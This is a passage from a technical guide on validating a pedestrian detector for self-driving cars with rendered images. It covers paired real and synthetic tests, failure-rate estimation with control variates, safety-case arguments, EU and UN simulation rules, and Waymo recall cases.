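Braking tests with a moving car need a dummy. For these tests, the developer should render the dummy instead of a child so that the synthetic and real images show the same thing. Photographs of dummies and people in the same harmless positions can show whether the detector treats them alike. To test weather effects, three of the studies in the mapping used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around real sensors or vehicles.

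**Mixing real and virtual parts** removes the need for a dummy. *Sim-on-Wheels*, another study in the mapping, combined a real vehicle with real sensors and controls and added virtual road users. In the example, the street, the light and the car's movement would be real, and only the child would be synthetic. But the program has to get the shadow on her coat and the edge of the van right, and in dusk scenes these details may determine the score.

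**Nearby real scenes** differ from the rare scene in a single respect. The developer may have no recording of a half-hidden child at dusk but several of half-hidden children in daylight and of fully visible children at dusk. Comparing real and synthetic scores on these scenes gives more information than comparing pass/fail verdicts. Suppose real scores average 0.02 lower than synthetic ones for half-hidden children in daylight and 0.05 lower for fully visible children at dusk. If the two effects add up, a rendered half-hidden child at dusk that scores 0.55 would score about 0.48 on the road, so its pass should count as a probable failure.

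However, the effects may not be additive, because errors in the renderer can interact, just as several conditions together caused the miss in scene I. Nearby scenes are therefore more useful for showing that a renderer is unreliable than for proving that it is reliable.

**Several simulators** help if they are independent. Suppose 15 of the 25 synthetic failures also occur in a second renderer, and 11 of these 15 are real. Keeping only those 15 raises the share of real failures from 48% to 73%, but drops one real failure that the second renderer does not reproduce. This is a good way to decide what to repair first, but it does not reduce false confidence. For that, the developer has to look at scenes that fail in either renderer. If the second renderer also fails on 3 of the 8 scenes that the first one missed, the two together find 15 of the 20 real failures.

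Two renderers that use the same 3D model of a coat are not independent. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not show that they match physical results, and they ask tool developers to document which models and assumptions their simulators share.

### A stricter limit for synthetic passes

If some of the gap remains, the developer can allow for it in the pass rule. Suppose that in the 200 pairs, 6 of the 8 cases of false confidence have synthetic scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose 18 of the 167 scenes that pass in both images also have synthetic scores in that range. The developer could require a score of 0.6 in synthetic tests while the car continues to brake at 0.5.

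| Limit for synthetic images | Synthetic failures | Of these, real | Real failures found | Real failures among the synthetic passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12 (48%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 175 (4.6%) |
| 0.6 | 49 | 18 (37%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 151 (1.3%) |

The stricter limit finds 50% more real failures, but it almost doubles the number of scenes that engineers have to look at. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider such a trade-off reasonable where false confidence has more serious consequences than false alarms, provided that the developer reports the increase in false alarms. The new limit also needs to be checked on other pairs.

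The two remaining cases of false confidence have synthetic scores above 0.6, so a moderately stricter limit can't catch them. The developer should examine them one by one, since a large difference in score often has a specific cause, such as a reflection on the wet road that the renderer left out.

### When to repeat the comparison

A paired test is valid only for the network, renderer and camera it was run with. Retraining the network is the change that matters most. Before retraining, the detector's miss rates on synthetic and real images were close (28% and 24%), so a paired test would have supported using rendered images. Relying on that result after retraining would have hidden most of the remaining misses.

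Repeating the test after retraining takes seconds, because the 200 pairs of images already exist and the developer only has to run the detector on them. Like the other real test images, the pairs must stay out of the training data, and the developer must not use them to adjust the camera model. If the developer changes the renderer, the program has to render the synthetic half again, which takes a little over three hours at one minute per image. A new camera requires the most work, because it also makes the real half out of date.

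## Estimate failure rates and use the results in a safety case

The developer of the pedestrian detector now has a list of failing scenes and a paired test that shows where synthetic and real verdicts agree. A safety case also has to state how often the car will miss a person on the road. (The detector's numbers in this section are illustrative.)

The search can't provide the network's failure rate, because it concentrates on scenes close to earlier failures. A longer run would probably raise the share of failing images even if the network and the streets stayed the same.

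### Weight each situation by how often it occurs

To get a rate, the developer divides all encounters with pedestrians into situations and measures two numbers for each. One is p, the situation's share of encounters on the road. The other is e, the detector's miss rate on random scenes from that situation. The overall miss rate is then

p₁·e₁ + p₂·e₂ + p₃·e₃ + …

| Situation | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Adds to the overall rate |
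| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-hidden child, dark coat, dusk | 0.2% | 30% | 0.06 points |
| Other people in dark coats at dusk | 3.8% | 20% | 0.76 points |
| Everyone else | 96% | 2.5% | 2.40 points |
| Total | 100% | | 3.22% |

Half-hidden children make up most of the search's results but add only 0.002 × 30% = 0.06 percentage points to the miss rate. Three quarters of all misses come from ordinary scenes because they are so common.

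The first row still matters, because a child who steps out from behind a van leaves the car about four metres to spare, while an adult in plain view at 50 metres gives the detector many more chances to detect them. This detector would meet an overall failure limit of 5%, but it would exceed a limit of 7% per situation, the failure rate that SMIRK's requirements allow for close pedestrians, in two of the three rows. The safety case therefore needs a limit for each situation as well as an overall limit.

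The shares are also estimates. If the 0.2% comes from 4 such children in 2,000 recorded encounters, the true share could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%, and its contribution to the total from 0.02 to 0.15 points. A half-point error in the last row's miss rate would shift the total by 0.48 points, so most of the real images used to estimate the total should show ordinary scenes.

Drawing 1,000 synthetic scenes in their natural proportions would yield only two half-hidden children at dusk. The developer can instead draw 100 of them and 900 other scenes, then correct for the changed proportions. Because these scenes now make up 10% of the sample instead of 0.2%, each counts as 0.2/10 = 0.02 of a scene. If the detector misses 30 of them, they count as 0.6 misses per 1,000, which is 0.06% again. This correction, called importance sampling, requires the probability with which the program picked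 each scene. A fixed sampling plan provides it, but in a genetic search the choice of each scene depends on all the earlier scores, so its probability is hard to calculate.

The 3.22% is the chance of missing a person in a single image, counting one image per encounter. If the car meets five people an hour in its braking zone, it will miss one about every six hours. American drivers, at an average of 25 miles per hour, have one fatal outcome in about 3.7 million hours. Most of the car's misses will last an image or two, or involve someone who never steps in front of it, but the safety case has to show this with image sequences and braking tests.

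False detections can't be counted per encounter, so their rate has to be given per hour of driving. SMIRK's limit of one false detection per thousand images would allow 108 an hour at 30 images a second. A car with such a detector would have to wait for several detections in a row before braking, which would use up some of the four metres.

### Sharpen a real estimate with synthetic images

The number of real images limits the precision of all these miss rates. If the detector misses 50 of 2,000 people in real images, the estimate is 2.5%, but the true rate could be from about 1.9% to 3.3%. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called control variates to narrow such a range with synthetic tests.

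The tester needs n real images, each with a synthetic copy, and k further synthetic images that have no real counterpart. Let F be 1 if the detector misses the person in a real image and 0 otherwise. G is the same for the synthetic copy, and G′ for a further synthetic image. The estimate of the real miss rate is

(1/n) · Σ(Fᵢ − β·Gᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ β·G′ⱼ.

This is the real miss rate plus a correction, β times the difference between the miss rate on the further synthetic images and the miss rate on the copies. If the detector does better on the copies than on the further images, the recorded scenes were probably easier than usual, and the estimate goes up. If the renderer makes everybody slightly too hard to detect, this raises both synthetic miss rates and largely cancels out in the difference.

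The factor β determines how strongly the synthetic results count. Its best value is k/(k+n) times the covariance of F and G, divided by the variance of G. The variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) · (1 − k/(k+n) · ρ²) · Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results. With no synthetic images, it is Var(F)/n.

In the 160 daylight pairs of the paired test, for example, the detector missed 5 people in the real images and 7 in the copies, including 4 in both, which gives a correlation of 0.66. If it also misses 6% of people in 20,000 further rendered daylight scenes, the best β is 0.56 and the estimate becomes 3.1% + 0.56 × (6% − 4.4%) = 4.0%. The standard error falls from 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points, about what 280 real images alone would give.

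At dusk, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.13, so the 40 dusk pairs provide about as much information as 41 real images. The method helps when results on synthetic images already match those on real images, so it adds almost nothing at dusk, where the developer most needs help. The correlation is also uncertain because there are so few misses. With three shared daylight misses instead of four, the daylight correlation would drop from 0.66 to 0.49.

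The next table shows how many real images would give the same precision as 2,000 real images plus synthetic ones.

| Correlation | 2,000 further synthetic images | 20,000 further synthetic images | Unlimited synthetic images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2,010 | 2,020 | 2,020 |
| 0.3 | 2,090 | 2,180 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 2,290 | 2,590 | 2,670 |
| 0.7 | 2,650 | 3,610 | 3,920 |
| 0.9 | 3,360 | 7,590 | 10,530 |

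A correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the effective number of real images, to about 3,900, while a correlation of 0.3 adds only about 200. Improving the renderer or the camera model therefore helps more than rendering millions of additional scenes.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested the method on recorded drives reconstructed in a simulator. They used 138 paired drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated ones to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre. At intersections and on curvy roads, the method reduced the variance of the estimates by 70% to 83%. They would have needed 807 real drives to estimate the distance at intersections as precisely.

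Those results are probably too optimistic for the pedestrian detector. A small simulator error barely changes a distance averaged over drives, but it can move a score across 0.5 and so change whether the detector misses a pedestrian. The method also allows the developer to use the synthetic score for G instead of the verdict, which may give a higher correlation.

In another test, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's command. The correlation rose to 0.62 and the variance fell by about 6%. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so achieving this without simulation would have taken about 6% more real tests, not the 38% they report. The 38% figure apparently does not count the 40 or 50 real tests used to train the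 model.

These estimates are valid only if both the real and the synthetic scenes follow the distribution on the road. If the developer fills the 20,000 further images with scenes from the search, and the detector fails on 40% of them, the daylight estimate becomes 3.1% + 0.56 × (40% − 4.4%) = 23%, which is meaningless as a failure rate on the road. An even grid of parameter values also gives a wrong estimate, because it contains fog as often as clear weather. The program has to draw each parameter value as often as it occurs on the road, in realistic combinations.

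Control variates therefore remove only part of the representativeness assumption. The pairs measure the renderer's average error, so the developer no longer has to assume it is zero, but still has to assume that the mix of scenes is right. Any gap in the recordings carries over into that mix. Luo and colleagues point out that real data collection often favours interesting or critical scenes, and that their method estimates an average and may not capture rare, severe failures.

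### Argue that the evidence is good enough

A miss rate supports a safety case only if there are good reasons to trust it. Burton and colleagues (2017) set out the main argument. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) examined how to get from a test result to a claim about performance on the road.

They wrote the claim as a contract. Whenever certain assumptions hold, for example that a person is in the braking zone and at least half visible, the detector meets its guarantees with at least a required probability. A tester can't check every possible input, so they test a sample and compare the result with a target. The argument is that reaching the target on the sample implies reaching the required probability on the road. For this to hold, the developer has to support four further claims:

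1. The sample can reveal the faults that would break the contract.
2. The sample is representative of the conditions in which the detector will work.
3. The measured value is demonstrably related to performance on the road.
4. The result carries over to the whole domain, including causes of failure that nobody knows about yet.

Burton and colleagues illustrated the first claim with a network trained on street images to detect pedestrians. They looked for feature maps, groups of units inside the network, that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images. Ten of these feature maps were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before this change and for 5% to 25% after it. A test set that contains some partly hidden people may therefore not reveal whether the network depends too much on legs.

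The experiment measured activity inside the network, not how many covered pedestrians it missed. Burton and colleagues had selected maps that respond to legs, so these maps were unsurprisingly less active when the legs were covered. In the one example they show, the network still detected a woman whose lower half was covered. Their concern is still useful for the test plan. The parameter "visible share of the body" does not distinguish a child whose legs are behind a parked car from one whose left side is behind a van, so the developer should add a parameter for which part is hidden.

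They also rated how well two kinds of evidence support the four claims. Test sets show realistic weaknesses but may share the biases of the training data and miss rare cases. Proofs that small changes to an image cannot change the result are sound for the images they cover, but how these proofs relate to performance on the road is unclear. They concluded that existing methods each provide evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case, and that a combination may be convincing.

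### A short argument for the pedestrian detector

The top-level claim is that missed and false detections cause no unacceptable risk when the car drives itself at up to 50 km/h in its domain. For missed detections, the developer might break it down like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule for one image follows from the braking problem | Stopping distance and time to collision | People more than half hidden for several seconds |
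| The tests can reveal the detector's faults | Hazard analysis, all pairs of values, search from several starting points | Causes missing from the parameter list |
| The labels are right | Inspection: at most 1% wrong labels among the passes | Errors that inspectors also overlook |
| The mix of scenes matches the road | 2,000 recorded encounters | Only 4 half-hidden children at dusk |
| Synthetic passes predict real passes | 200 paired scenes | 1 of 153 fails on the road in daylight, 7 of 22 at dusk |
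| The miss rate is acceptable in every situation | Weighted estimate, limits for each situation | 20% to 30% missed at dusk |

Each claim is necessary, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If the developer were 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts were independent, the probability that all six hold would be only about 74%.

The weakest part of the argument is the fifth claim at dusk. Almost a third of the dusk scenes that pass in the renderer fail on the road, so even thousands of passes in rendered dusk scenes would add little support. The developer has to use real images for dusk, and those show that the detector misses one in five people in dark coats, so the argument is reasonable in daylight but fails at dusk.

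If lidar misses 5% of these people, adding it could repair the argument, but only if the two sensors fail independently. The developer can check this on the 200 real dusk encounters, in which the camera missed 40 people. If they do fail independently, lidar should miss about 2 of those 40. If it misses 8, the two together miss 4% of people instead of 1%. Alternatively, the developer can exclude dusk from the domain until the evidence improves, which makes the claim narrower but easier to defend.

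### What standards and regulators require

The main standard for this kind of failure is ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken. When Burton and colleagues wrote in 2019, it was a preliminary document aimed at driver assistance. The full standard, published in 2022, also covers automated driving. Developers who follow it set criteria for acceptable risk, test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar thinking to components that use AI, including their training and test data. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard. Neither document specifies a miss rate that a renderer must reproduce, and companies follow both voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

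In the European Union, binding rules exist. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and one part of it covers virtual tests. Authorities assess a simulation by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Several of the detailed requirements match steps in the pedestrian example:

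- The manufacturer has to justify that the tolerance between simulated and real results is acceptable for the purpose of the test.
- The simulated data must sufficiently reflect the operational design domain.
- The manufacturer has to store every version of the tools that produced data for the approval, and be able to trace each result to its setup.
- If a simulation involves chance, the manufacturer has to state its variance and be able to repeat a run exactly.
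- The manufacturer must list the scenarios used to validate the simulation and the limits of their parameters.

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance, so the choice of measure matters. In the paired test, the average miss rates were 12.5% and 10%, which may look close enough. If the developer instead allows at most 5% of synthetic passes to fail on the road in any situation, the renderer meets the limit in daylight but far exceeds it at dusk. The assessment also has to define the "envelope" within which the tool may support an approval, which for this renderer would include daylight and exclude dusk.

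The regulation also defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This wording seems to favour comparing risk situation by situation, although an authority might accept an overall comparison.

The rules on virtual tests were still in place in late 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March, mainly to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, but left the part on simulation unchanged. A separate UN regulation, available in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, covers assistance systems that a driver supervises and has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

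On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the same requirements for automated driving under two international agreements, as UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this.

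According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the second text requires manufacturers to provide virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring after launch. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on the safety case instead of a single performance figure. The Emirati news agency WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools also have to meet strict credibility criteria.

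Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In an official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. WAM expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but that doesn't apply to this regulation.

Some details are also unsettled. For a guidance document that was still a draft in the spring, the European Commission proposed that assessors may run confirmatory tests virtually, but that these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation*, 2026). Under this proposal, an assessor would have to confirm the pedestrian detector's dusk results with real tests.

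### What a fleet adds

Even a good safety case at launch contains assumptions that only driving can test. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton writes that a perfect argument will never be possible at design time. He therefore wants continuous monitoring in the field to find unknown weaknesses in the network and wrong assumptions about its surroundings.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports, based on the NHTSA filing, that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On faster roads, the cars might detect standing water and slow down but not stop. That sounds more like a wrong decision than a missed detection.

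The second recall followed in June. Since early April, Waymo cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports 3,871 recalled vehicles and at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars "did not recognise" the signs. A camera network may have missed or misclassified the signs, or the driving software may have detected them without acting on them. The published descriptions don't settle which happened, so the recall is not evidence of a perception error.

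Both cases show that tests before launch can miss situations that the software handles badly. Waymo runs large simulations and had driven many millions of miles, yet its fleet still met such situations. The pedestrian detector's parameter table does not include flooded roads or closed ramps. A weakness in shared software is present in every car that runs it, and regulators estimated that the flooding defect affected 100% of the recalled cars.

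A third event is closer to the running example. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating. According to Waymo, as reported by Motor1, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. If that is right, the detector worked and the car still hit the child, so the safety case needs braking tests as well as image tests. A recording of such a crash is also a rare opportunity for paired testing. The developer can rebuild the scene, check that the detector gives the same result on the rendered scene as on the recording, and then search for failures in variations with less light or a darker coat.

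The example car can collect such cases without waiting for a crash. Whenever lidar finds a person-sized object in the braking zone and the camera doesn't, the car stores the images. After a few months, the developer has real misses from many streets and can divide their number by the number of encounters to estimate the miss rate. The record doesn't include people missed by both sensors or any data from cities where the fleet doesn't drive.

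Before deployment, the developer should write down which field results would invalidate the safety case. In the exposure table above, half-hidden children in dark coats at dusk make up 0.2% of encounters, and the recordings were consistent with a share of up to 0.5%. If the fleet's first 10,000 encounters include 60 such children instead of 20, their share is 0.6% and they add 0.18 points to the miss rate instead of 0.06. The total miss rate would hardly change, but the car would meet its most dangerous situation three times as often as estimated in the safety case. Agreeing in advance on a response, such as not driving at dusk until the developer has revised the estimate, avoids having to negotiate one after the data arrive.
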